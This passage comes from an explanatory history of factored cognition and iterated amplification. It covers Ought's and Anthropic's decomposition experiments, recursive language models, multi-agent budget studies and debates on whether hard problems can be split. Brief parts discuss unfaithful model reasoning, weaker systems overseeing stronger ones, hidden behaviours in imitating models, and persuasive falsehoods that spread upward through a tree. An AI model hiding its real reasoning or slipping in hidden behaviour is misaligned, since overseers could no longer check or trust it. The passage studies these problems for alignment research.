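Christiano left OpenAI early in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that began with theoretical work. Its first report, in December 2021, was about how to train a model to tell people what it knows about a situation that they can't check for themselves. The physics debates had exposed a similar difficulty. ARC was looking for a way to get honest answers even where no chain of checkable steps was available.

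This change of priorities doesn't show that Christiano had given up on amplification. He had helped manage OpenAI's book-summarisation project, and he was still on Ought's board in 2023. His $900,000 donation, announced a month after the film-review results, also suggests that the results had not discouraged him from supporting Ought, though he may have promised the money earlier.

OpenAI published the book summaries in September 2021, after he had left. They partly kept its 2018 promise to put an actual person in the loop, but without distillation the team never ran the full cycle on a real task. When Ought's staff were asked in August 2022 who was still interested in factored cognition, they named Alex Gray at OpenAI and Sam Bowman at New York University, and said Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind was keen to advance its machine-learning side.

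## Decomposition by capable language models since 2022

GPT-2 rarely split a question the way a person would. Later models can write plausible subquestions on almost any subject, and a program can send each one to a fresh copy of the model that is given nothing else. These copies are identical, do not tire and carry no memory between workspaces, so they match the tree in the theory much more closely than Ought's participants did. Researchers can now test whether a tree of context-limited calls, with splits chosen by the model, beats a single long run of the same model on the same budget, which was not feasible in 2018. So far, trees have done better on material too long or too dense to process in one go. On other tasks, they have mostly matched the single run or done worse.

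### Why the budget has to be equal

A decomposition tree makes many model calls, so it usually uses far more computation than a single answer. If it scores higher, decomposition may be the reason, but the same model might have done equally well by reasoning for longer. Christiano and colleagues did not need to separate these explanations in 2018, because they expected distillation to produce a model that could give any better answers with little computation, however much the tree had used.

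Developers can also let a model think for an hour and train the next model to give the resulting answer straight away, without building a tree of subquestions. A tree is then worth building only if it reaches answers that the long run misses, or if its steps are useful in some other way, such as being easy to check.

Researchers measure budgets differently, and the choice can decide the result. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports a pilot in which one agent handling customer-service conversations read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. A team of agents reads many of the same instructions several times, so a limit on all tokens would mainly penalise the team for rereading. Yang and Shi therefore limited the tokens each system wrote, including hidden reasoning. Other studies limit only thinking tokens or compare costs in dollars.

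### Ought's programs for reading papers

An early experiment with GPT-3 included a rough control for computation. EleutherAI, a research collective, gave the model nested sums such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. When ten worked examples showed it how to simplify one bracket at a time, GPT-3 got 66 per cent of the shallowest sums right and 17 per cent of the deepest. When it had to answer directly, it got 15 per cent and under 2 per cent. The researchers then padded the direct version with blank tokens so that the model did as much processing as in the step-by-step version. Its accuracy fell slightly, so the improvement came from the written steps and not from the extra processing.

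The examples also supplied the method for solving the problems. On MathQA, a set of word problems that no single procedure solves, GPT-3 scored between 21 and 22 per cent with or without worked solutions, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

In 2022 Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a library for building such systems, and a tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*. ICE records every call a program makes to a language model, so a developer can open the tree of calls and find the step that went wrong. The *Primer* explains how to write programs that answer questions recursively, run debates or verify answers.

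Ought's staff used ICE to improve the way Elicit read scientific papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, started with a simple program, ran it on papers for which they knew the right answers, looked for the failing step, and split or rewrote that step. Then they repeated the process. Accuracy on papers held back for testing rose on every task:

- from 71 to 98 per cent for whether a medical trial used a placebo (48 trials)
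- from 25 to 65 per cent for what the placebo was (20 trials)
- from 53 to 70 per cent for how well patients kept to their treatment (135 groups of patients)
- from 38 to 69 per cent for readers' questions about papers on language processing (100 questions).

The gains seem to have come more from checking every paragraph of a paper than from breaking the reasoning into steps. The original program ranked the paragraphs and showed the model only the top one. It misjudged 14 trials, all of which had a placebo, and each time the ranking had missed the best evidence. The improved program asked the model about every paragraph and combined the answers. It also had a more sophisticated branch, modelled on the researchers' own reasoning, that listed the groups in each trial and asked whether any looked like a placebo group, but this contributed almost nothing. A simple keyword search scored 94 per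 cent on whether a trial had a placebo, though only 10 per cent on describing the placebo.

On the other two tasks, about half of the gain came from showing the model examples of good answers, which involves no decomposition. Reppert and colleagues wrote that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. People designed nearly all of the decompositions, and the paper did not compare them with a single run on an equal budget.

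### What isolation costs

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has used a model to run something very close to the test of isolation that Ought planned in 2018 and never reported. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, put 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model in several ways, including these three:

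- In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one context and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them one after another, still in one context.
- In factored decomposition, the model writes subquestions, and separate calls answer them without seeing the original question. The model revises its list as answers arrive, and a final call answers the original question from the collected subanswers.

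One of the questions was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. It splits easily into a subquestion about each band and a comparison.

The researchers also tested faithfulness, or whether the written reasoning actually led to the answer. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and measured how much the final answer changed. Then they added misleading hints to the questions, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer.

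| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Isolated subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading hints (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and answering the subquestions in isolation lowered it by another 3.8. Accuracy with isolated subquestions was between 3.4 and 5.3 points below chain of thought on all four question sets. The researchers also had to help the model write subquestions by refining a set of 14 example questions by hand, partly because some subquestions made no sense outside their original context.

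In return, the answer depended much more on the written steps. A call that counts the members of Guster doesn't receive the original question, so a hint there can't affect its count. If the average changes in the table carry over to the average accuracies, accuracy on questions with a misleading hint would be about 75 per cent with chain of thought and about 78 per cent with isolated subquestions. Isolation might then be more accurate when someone is trying to steer the answer.

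### A million moves without a mistake

Splitting a task into very small pieces has had its clearest success on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models in 2025 could usually solve five or six disks in one run without tools, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved 20 disks, or 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, relatively cheap OpenAI model.

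In each call, the model reads the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. The system samples answers to each step until one is k votes ahead of every other. It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these tended to come from calls in which the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

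If a call is right with probability p and all wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, the chance that every one of s steps comes out right is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would complete the million moves without voting about once in 10⁴⁵⁶ attempts. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of success to about 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which needs more than three million calls. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need only slightly more calls per step.

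Voting over repeated samples is a form of the ensembling that Ought began to look into in 2019, when careless slips were ruining its trees. It works here because the slips are nearly independent. When the researchers ran the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, no move went wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full solution needed 18 rounds of sampling before one answer won the vote. Voting does not protect against a mistake that most voters share, and Ought's judges often made the same mistakes, because a misleading quote from a film review would fool several of them.

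The researchers also supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. They distinguish having an insight from executing it, and they tested only execution. A model that can run code could print all the moves with a short program. They accept this but say they wanted to learn how far reliable execution can scale. Their result shows, on a much larger scale than Affable's lambda-calculus demonstration, that workers with almost no context can execute a program somebody else has found. They report promising preliminary results on multiplying large numbers with a version in which model calls also propose ways to split the problem and vote on them.

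Isolated one-move calls have since become a standard baseline. *LEAD* (2026) uses them on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. Such calls are attractive because their context contains no earlier errors to build on.

### Letting the model choose the split

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced a system that comes much closer to the tree that iterated amplification needs. The system stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment. The top-level model receives only the text's length, a short opening excerpt and instructions for accessing the rest. It writes code that searches or divides the text, calls a language model on the pieces and stores the results in more variables. If deeper recursion is allowed, the called models can do the same. Mosaic's pointers served a similar purpose to these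 variables.

The researchers tested this with GPT-5 as the top-level model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini answering the calls. They used four tasks: questions about large codebases, research questions with 1,000 documents supplied, questions that require classifying almost every line of a long list, and questions about pairs of entries in such a list. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets.

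| | Code | 1,000 documents | Whole list | Pairs in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one call | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| With programming, no calls to other models | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| One level of calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Three levels of calls | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

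The second row is the fairest comparison, because that model can also search and split the text but must do all the reasoning itself. Splitting the work clearly beat it on the two list tasks. One level of calls added 20 points on the whole-list questions for six cents more, and scored higher on the pairs questions at about half the cost. These are the best results so far for trees of calls at a comparable budget. However, they rest on only 50 and 20 questions respectively, and the splits are simple: most calls classify a batch of lines, and the program counts the results.

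On the other two tasks, nearly all of the gain came from the programming environment. A coding agent that kept the documents in a file and did not use this recursion scored 94 on the document task, slightly higher than any of the trees.

Qwen3-Coder, a weaker, open model, gained much less from extra levels. Its score on code questions fell from 66 without calls to 44 with three levels, while the cost rose from $0.18 to $1.65. Zhang and colleagues traced this to programming errors, which a model passes down the tree when it calls other models. In 2019, models were too weak at splitting tasks for trees of them to work, but by 2025 the outcome depended on which model did the splitting.

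Even a strong model can choose a bad way to divide a problem. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a benchmark whose problems consist of interdependent parts. It solved 38.7 per cent alone and 50.6 per cent with recursive calls. Recursive calls raised its score from 36.6 to 93.0 per cent in chess, but lowered it from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science. When the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, its scores rose to 32.0 in mathematics, 46.0 in computer science and 65.6 overall. So people still had to give the model some guidance on the division, even though the problems were made of parts.

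### One model or a team on the same budget

Most of the other evidence comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which several models, or several copies of one model, work together. Only some of these systems split the question, while others give every agent the whole question and combine the answers, which is closer to ensembling than to factored cognition.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared both kinds with a single run, giving every system the same cap on thinking tokens. Each question required several facts in sequence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two question sets and four models.

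| | 1,000 thinking tokens | 10,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Question split into successive steps | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Question split into parallel subtasks | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Whole question to four specialised roles | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Whole question to two debaters | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Whole question to independent workers, then a judge | 33.3 | 42.0 |

With more tokens, the systems that gave every agent the whole question nearly caught up with the single run, but the two that split the question did not. The single run was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, where no system could reason usefully. It also used fewer of its allowed tokens.

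Tran and Kiela examined the written reasoning of the single run and the step-by-step team to see why their results differed. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single run correctly answered 124 questions that the team missed, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single run missed. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things and sometimes drifted from the conditions in the question, but the same breadth helped it on the questions that only it answered correctly.

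They also give a theoretical argument. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single run can see, and M the messages that agents pass on. Since the agents write M using only C, a result in information theory called the data processing inequality says that

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M),$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any, just as the worker with the heating bill never mentioned the third tenant in a year. This holds for an ideal reasoner that can use everything it sees. A real model may do better with a short, clear note than with a hundred pages that contain the same fact, so the inequality doesn't settle what happens in practice.

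Tran and Kiela therefore damaged the text in various ways. When they replaced 70 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the step-by-step team did clearly better than the single run. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single run still did better. Splitting the task helped when a single run could no longer tell relevant information from misleading information, and length alone did not produce that effect.

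Stronger models may also gain less from working in teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations and found that teams bring diminishing returns once a single agent does well, which their rule of thumb puts at about 45 per cent accuracy. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 further comparisons, but each used only 20 tasks. With so few tasks, a single agent can score low by chance, which makes the team look helpful. According to Yang and Shi, the statistical effect behind the threshold also disappears under a stricter analysis.

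Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In their team of agents, one talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. Across about 7,950 conversations with six models, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points. Where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without any limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

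A design fault probably made the team's results worse than they had to be. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent did not exactly follow about three quarters of the planner's orders to change records. Yang and Shi had committed in advance to fixing such a fault and rerunning the experiment, but they reported results from the original system and noted that this departed from their plan. Their result is strong evidence about this team but weaker evidence about teams in general.

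Some results favor teams. In *AgentBalance* (2025), single models often did worse than teams at the same token cost. But those teams could use different models for different roles, so part of their advantage may come from choosing the right model for each job.

### When one run lasts for hours

Ought's ten-minute workspaces simulated an assistant too weak to handle a whole problem. Language models now work on a single task for hours, reading files, running code and correcting their own mistakes. A model working this way keeps context that workers in a decomposition tree would have to write down for each other, so the capability argument for very short pieces is much weaker.

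By Meyerson and colleagues' own formula, the extra cost of using longer pieces shrinks as models become more reliable. If each call covers m steps and the system compares the calls' answers as before, the cost of the whole task grows by a factor of about 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance of getting a single step right, because a vote is correct only if every step in the call is. With calls of 1,000 steps and the same lead in votes, the task costs about 23,000 times as much as with one-step calls if the model errs once in 100 steps, 2.7 times as much if it errs once in 1,000, and 1.1 times as much if it errs once in 10,000. The formula assumes that errors do not become more frequent as a run gets longer. Meyerson and colleagues think they do, which would make long calls cost even more.

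Long runs still involve handovers. When a run outgrows the text that the model can read at once, the system usually summarises the work so far and continues from the summary, which loses details just as the players' notes did in Relay. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent that worked this way scored 0.1 on the pairs questions, while one level of recursive calls scored 58. Trees still do better when the answer depends on nearly everything in a large body of text.

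The ambitious form of the factored cognition hypothesis also survives, because it concerns whether a tree keeps improving as it grows. A tree of hour-long calls could in principle outperform one hour-long call, just as a tree of ten-minute workers was supposed to outperform one worker. The equal-budget studies give this little support, since accuracy in Tran and Kiela's tests barely rose after 2,000 tokens for both the single run and the teams that split the question. But those questions are short, so there is little reason to expect a large tree to help much with them.

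The safety case is harder to defend. When Ought argued for supervising a system's process, small steps made weak models useful and left a record that people could check. Reppert and colleagues wrote in 2023 that process supervision was ahead because models were weak. They expected that, without better tools for process supervision, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". If one long run is now at least as accurate as a series of small steps, developers have to value the record enough to accept the drawbacks of working in small steps. At Anthropic in 2023, isolating the steps raised the share of wrong answers from 14.0 to 18.2 per cent, a 30 per cent increase. Somebody who reviews drug trials might accept the extra mistakes to get a record they can check, but a company competing on test scores probably would not.

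A long run also leaves a written record, but readers cannot assume that the record explains the result. Anthropic's experiment showed that a model can reach much the same answer after someone inserts mistakes into its written reasoning.

Making the pieces longer does not fully solve the problem either, since their small size was largely what made them checkable. Ought argued that little can be hidden in a call that only looks for a placebo in one paragraph, but that in an hour-long call the model makes plans, weighs alternatives and decides what to leave out. A tree of ten such calls has only ten steps to inspect, but each is about as hard to check as the whole job would be for a weaker system.

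This leaves factored evaluation in a better position than factored generation, because a long run can produce the answer by any means and short isolated calls can check parts of it. The checking costs money but does not make the answer worse. Yang and Shi cite an earlier example from the airline tasks, in which verifiers compared an agent's actions with the conversation and added 6 to 12 points to the rate at which the agent completed the same task four times in a row. But the airline's database shows whether the agent succeeded, so the outcome is again measurable.

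### One round of training, on the splitter

None of these projects runs the full loop of amplification, distillation and repetition with a strong model. Zhang and colleagues come nearest. They had the large Qwen3-Coder model break tasks into trees of calls, which a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, answered. They then trained the small model on 1,000 of the transcripts to imitate the large model's decisions at the top of the tree. The small model's scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent, although it had trained on unrelated tasks, and it ran more than three times as fast.

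In the terms of OpenAI's 2018 experiments, this trains H′, the model that learns to split questions, but not X, the model that learns to answer without splitting. The trained model therefore still needs the tree of subquestions. The training examples also came from a larger model, so the experiment does not show that a model can improve itself. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) likewise studies how models learn to work recursively, reading only the text of the current subproblem and returning only its answer. Reppert and colleagues left distillation to future work, describing it as a way to make complicated decompositions efficient enough to compete.

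The results since 2022 suggest one reason why the missing step, training a model to give a tree's answers directly, is hard. Trees have outperformed single runs when the work was too large for one pass, such as making a million moves in a puzzle or comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list. A model can hardly learn to do that much work in one short answer. Evans and colleagues made this point in 2019 about multiplying large numbers. A model could more plausibly learn to give the tree's answers directly on short questions that need several facts, but for those questions a single long run already provides training answers that are at least as good.

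## Whether hard problems can be split at all

Capable models now split some tasks well and others badly, roughly as critics of iterated amplification had long expected. They argue that much hard thinking can't be divided among workers who each see only a fragment, however able the workers are. If they are right, Ought's experiments stalled because the factored cognition hypothesis was false. Their evidence comes mostly from ordinary organisations, and the replies depend on how a tree of copies differs from a company.

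### The argument from companies

John Wentworth made this case in 2022 in a post that he called an uncharitable rant, written to convey his intuitions and not his considered view. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders tend to blame the failings of real bureaucracies on office politics, which a tree of well-meaning copies would avoid. Wentworth answered that most bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help. His argument goes roughly like this:

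1. Splitting a problem requires interfaces, or agreements about what each part hands to the others, and people who can make the parts fit together. Both are scarce.
2. This scarcity makes organisations incompetent even when everyone in them means well.
3. A tree of workers with a few minutes each would need more interfaces than any company, so it would suffer from the same scarcity.
4. Companies have therefore already shown how badly people split thinking work, as anyone who has worked at one with more than a dozen employees can confirm.
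5. To align AI this way, people would have to split the problem, then its subproblems, and so on. A single subproblem that nobody can split without missing something crucial could ruin the result.

Wentworth accepted that some work, such as production-line work, splits well. A firm that makes bicycle wheels and one that makes frames need to agree on little more than the width of the axle. He was much more optimistic about splitting problems in mathematics than problems that involve the real world. But he thought an alignment method that relies on splitting problems needs nearly all of them to be splittable.

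Suppose a project contains 500 subproblems, and people can split 99 per cent of problems of that kind. If each one is an independent draw, the chance that they can split all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7 per cent. However, an unsplittable subproblem blocks the tree only if it is too big for one worker and every way of dividing the project includes it. A subproblem that takes two hours of continuous thought will block a tree of ten-minute workers, but a worker with a whole day can do it. The fifth step therefore counts much more against very short workspaces than against decomposition in general.

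### Knowledge that has to overlap

A commenter who had worked on many design teams agreed with Wentworth and described how the splitting fails. Ten people can design a better product than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until each understands much of the whole task. Any simplified description of one part leaves out details that matter for another. The commenter expected a project with 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, to collapse.

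In a previous job, the commenter sketched algorithms, read laser and chip specifications, and worked out what users needed, without being the best person for any of these tasks. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was to change the algorithm. In a tree of workers, the one given the laser question would report that no suitable laser exists, and someone higher up would have to suspect the algorithm without knowing much about lasers or algorithms.

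Another reader objected that companies benefit from dividing up work, since the value of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator rises roughly in line with their number of employees. Wentworth replied that companies hire more people because the companies are already valuable, and pointed out that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also noted that 100 people can always match one person by letting one of them do everything. The question for decomposition is whether they can match that person when each of them does only a small share of the work.

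A later reader guessed from experience of software projects that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, at least up to 100 people. On that guess, 100 people produce only ten times as much as one person. That inefficiency would ruin most companies but not necessarily iterated amplification, because distillation keeps the work needed per question from growing with the tree. The method fails if a larger tree gives no better answers than a smaller one. Companies are poor evidence of whether that happens, because their employees can spend months building up shared knowledge, which the isolated workers in a tree are not allowed to do.

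### Messages that win by being persuasive

Wentworth also thought that a large tree would select for persuasive falsehoods. A worker far down the tree might ignore the assigned subquestion and instead reply with a claim that the person at the top urgently needs to know, along with an argument for it. If the argument is compelling, the next person passes it on, whether or not the claim is true. A large tree produces many such messages, and the most compelling ones reach the top.

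A simple model shows when this becomes serious. Let ε be the chance that a worker writes such a message, b the number of subquestions per question, r the chance that each person above includes the message in their own answer, and D the number of levels below the root question. The expected number of these messages in the final answer is

$$E = \varepsilon \sum_{d=1}^{D} (b\,r)^d .$$

Here br is the number of subquestions per question times the chance that a reader passes such a message on. The expected total grows exponentially with depth if br is above 1 and stays small at any depth if it is below 1. With two subquestions per question and one worker in 500 writing such a message, the expected total never exceeds 0.01 if each reader passes it on 40 per cent of the time. At 60 per cent, it is 0.06 with ten levels and 2.8 with 30. With 100 subquestions per question, exponential growth starts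 when readers pass on just over 1 per cent of such messages.

Using copies of one worker may make matters worse, because an argument that fools one copy will probably fool most of them. Different people have different blind spots, so a message that fools one person may not fool the next. Workers' replies can be restricted, for example to a single number. This prevents a worker from attaching a plea to the person at the top, but also from warning anyone that the question rests on a mistake.

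According to Wentworth, none of this requires bad intentions. People reflexively play down evidence against their own answers and tend to blame someone else's part of the work when something goes wrong. Answers without awkward doubts are also more convincing, so they spread further. Shah agreed that this kind of selection could be a major problem, but he knew of no good real-world evidence that it is enough on its own to make teams not worth having.

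Another commenter thought the problem might come from a lack of contact with reality, and asked whether the tree would do better if its workers could run experiments. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if they could. He also thought that copies of himself would probably resist such messages, because they would be looking out for them, but he distrusted this intuition. He wrote that most people probably believe a bureaucracy of their own copies would outperform the existing ones, and that most of them are probably wrong.

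Ought's experiments with malicious experts come closest to a test, and the experts' misleading quotes did fool judges. But those experts were trying to deceive, and their quotes did not have to get past a long chain of readers.

### Workers with the same interests

Wei Dai, though himself sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth had not shown that it would share the failings of companies. Economists attribute most of the inefficiency in organisations to people wanting different things. If everyone in their models shared the same goals, most of the cost of doing business would disappear. It would then be hard to explain why large firms exist, since independent contractors could buy and sell work among themselves.

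Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature. He thought the main difficulty was credit assignment, or working out which contributions made a result better or worse. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, but he considered it at least as much a problem of information. For example, a steel factory's managers can learn from the price of steel how badly others need it, and they would need to know that even if everyone wanted the same thing.

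Another participant gave the example of a shared house in the early months of the Covid pandemic, where the housemates spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection that someone brought home, and then spent far less time negotiating. They had trusted each other to be honest all along, but the negotiations had taken so long because nobody knew how much a walk was worth to someone else.

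Wei Dai accepted the example but did not think it settled the matter. Working out someone else's costs takes a lot of labour, but an infinite tree has unlimited free labour. He asked why workers with common interests and unlimited labour would still fail the way companies do.

Wentworth replied that start-ups of about 20 people still had plenty of coordination problems, even though hardly anyone in them was out for personal credit. When a commenter suggested that a tree could spend 99 per cent of its effort on checking and organising its own work, Wentworth answered that the tree would also have to do that work, which is about as hard as aligning AI.

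Wei Dai showed that the comparison with companies needs an argument that Wentworth had not fully supplied. Wentworth's best evidence in reply was the start-ups, but they had 20 people and limited time, so they can't show what unlimited labour could do. That question matters less in practice, because nobody can build a tree with unlimited labour.

### One protocol and 2¹⁰⁰ workers

Shah also expected the base model in a tree of copies to be simply trying to do its task, unlike a typical company employee, though he conceded that building such a model may be the hard part. He thought that copies could use much more elaborate working methods than a company's employees, because a model has to learn a new procedure only once, while each employee has to learn it separately.

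Suppose a protocol for judging arguments takes 20 hours to learn. Teaching it to Ought's 60 participants would have taken 1,200 hours, equal to eight weeks of their combined work at the October 2019 rate. A model has to be trained only once, whether the tree has 60 workers or 60 billion. Shah suspected, though not very confidently, that Relay's players could have done significantly better if they had agreed on a protocol in advance.

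Wentworth accepted this point. But he argued that if elaborate protocols are what will make HCH work better than companies, they should be much more prominent in the proposals, and testing them on people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with doing some of this and knew of nobody else who had.

Shah's other main argument was that a bureaucracy far larger than any human organisation could use entirely different strategies. After 100 rounds of amplification and distillation with two subquestions per question, the model approximates a bureaucracy of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or roughly 10³⁰. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any idea by supposing that the trend against it reverses at some enormous size.

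Shah then conceded that size is a reason for optimism only if each tree is at least slightly better than the next smaller one. If every round improves the answers by 1 per cent, they are 2.7 times as good after 100 rounds, but if every round makes them 1 per cent worse, 37 per cent of the original quality is left. The trees' enormous size therefore doesn't show whether splitting works, only how much depends on whether the first small effect is positive or negative.

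Shah and Wentworth ended by comparing their intuitions about teams made up of copies of themselves. Shah imagined a coalition of Shahs doing far better than one Shah, as long as they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought a group of Wentworths would basically do fine, though mainly because they would end up using only a few copies, and that a small team of them would do far better than he could alone. So they disagreed only about larger teams. Neither had any data on teams of copies. Researchers have since built such teams from language models, and on short questions the teams have mostly failed to beat a single run.

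### Workers who live for a day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had asked in 2018 what a tree of workers could do if none of them lived long enough to understand the problem. He imagined copies of a person who knows arithmetic, is bright enough to learn algebra by evening, and stops existing after one day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses curvature information without calculating all of it. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain the method to someone who didn't really understand calculus.

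Such workers could blindly carry out the steps of a program that invents the method. But Yudkowsky argued that their good intentions would then make no difference. He compared them to the person in John Searle's Chinese Room, who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like. Similarly, workers who don't understand the technology their tree is inventing can't tell whether it serves good or bad ends.

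Christiano agreed that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. He expected harm to come from particular kinds of optimisation, and he planned to start with weak agents that don't do these kinds and combine them in ways that don't introduce them. He also agreed that if the agents ended up running a harmful optimiser, the method would have gained nothing. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be split.

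Yudkowsky also attacked the comparison with AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo. He argued that if a Go program's moves improve with running time only up to a point, training it to imitate its own longer runs will never take it past that point unless something outside the program, such as the rules of Go, determines which moves were better. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. But he believed that people, even if each had only a short time, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

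Yudkowsky was willing to believe that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but he doubted that people who live for one day and have an IQ of 90 would ever invent the wheel. He and Christiano therefore disagreed about whether notes passed between short-lived workers can replace one person's growing understanding. Relay's players had trouble using notes this way, but they were strangers with ten minutes each.

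Yudkowsky's remaining objections concerned trust. If a model imitated a person exactly, he saw no reason to fear hidden additions, such as a program that solves Rubik's cubes but secretly sends out phone signals. But he thought exact imitation would require an AI much more capable than the person. Christiano agreed that he could not rely on exact imitation, and hoped instead that smarter systems could oversee weaker ones. They also agreed that making an AI a million times slower would render a method useless, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a method.

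Christiano proposed that he and Yudkowsky look for simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and test them. He thought a tree could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization, but he didn't know what Yudkowsky would consider harder. Their exchange did not produce such a task. Yudkowsky concluded that the proposal could not work unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence, but still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

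### What a failed experiment could have shown

Ought may not have designed its experiments to refute factored cognition. Shah remembered, with some uncertainty, that Ought focused on the hardest cases to find where factored cognition was weakest, and he guessed that Ought considered failure quite likely. In another discussion, a participant described Ought's strategy as trying things that would support a case for safety if they worked, rather than things whose failure would imply that factored cognition was impossible.

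These strategies call for different tasks. Suppose someone thinks the factored cognition hypothesis is equally likely to be true or false. The invented success rates below show how much each outcome should change that person's mind.

| | Success rate if the hypothesis is true | Success rate if it is false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard task, small tree | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
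| Easy task, well-trained team | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |

Success on a hard task would be striking, but failure would be only weak evidence against the idea that hard problems can be split, because a small tree would probably have failed anyway. Failure on an easy task would count against the idea more. The mid-textbook mathematics exercises that Ought proposed in its May 2018 talk were hard tasks in this sense. The participant who described Ought's strategy did not expect a small group of people to solve them without extra tricks, such as automated splitting or the reuse of earlier steps.

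Ought's tasks were much easier, and one capable person could probably have finished most of them in a single sitting. But the participants had not practised together and did not have enough time, so poor results on these tasks were not serious evidence against the hypothesis.

Wentworth considered such experiments almost unnecessary, arguing that existing organisations provide far more evidence, at a far lower cost, than any laboratory study could. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* also lists observing how institutions solve similar problems among the things that could change Christiano's mind.

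One commenter objected that comparisons with programs or insects would suggest different conclusions than comparisons with human institutions. Large programs do consist of small functions that mostly see only their own inputs, but someone who understood the problem usually had to decide what each function should do. Ought was testing whether workers who don't understand the whole problem can make that decision.

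### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed a different kind of test, known as sandwiching. Non-experts try to get good work out of a model that knows a lot about a field such as medicine, and researchers score the result against the judgment of experts. Cotra agreed with Wentworth that the experts must play no part in the training, not even by supplying data, because the method is meant for cases where no human expert exists. Unlike the participants in Ought's film-review experiment, who lacked only the text, the non-experts in sandwiching lack the field's concepts.

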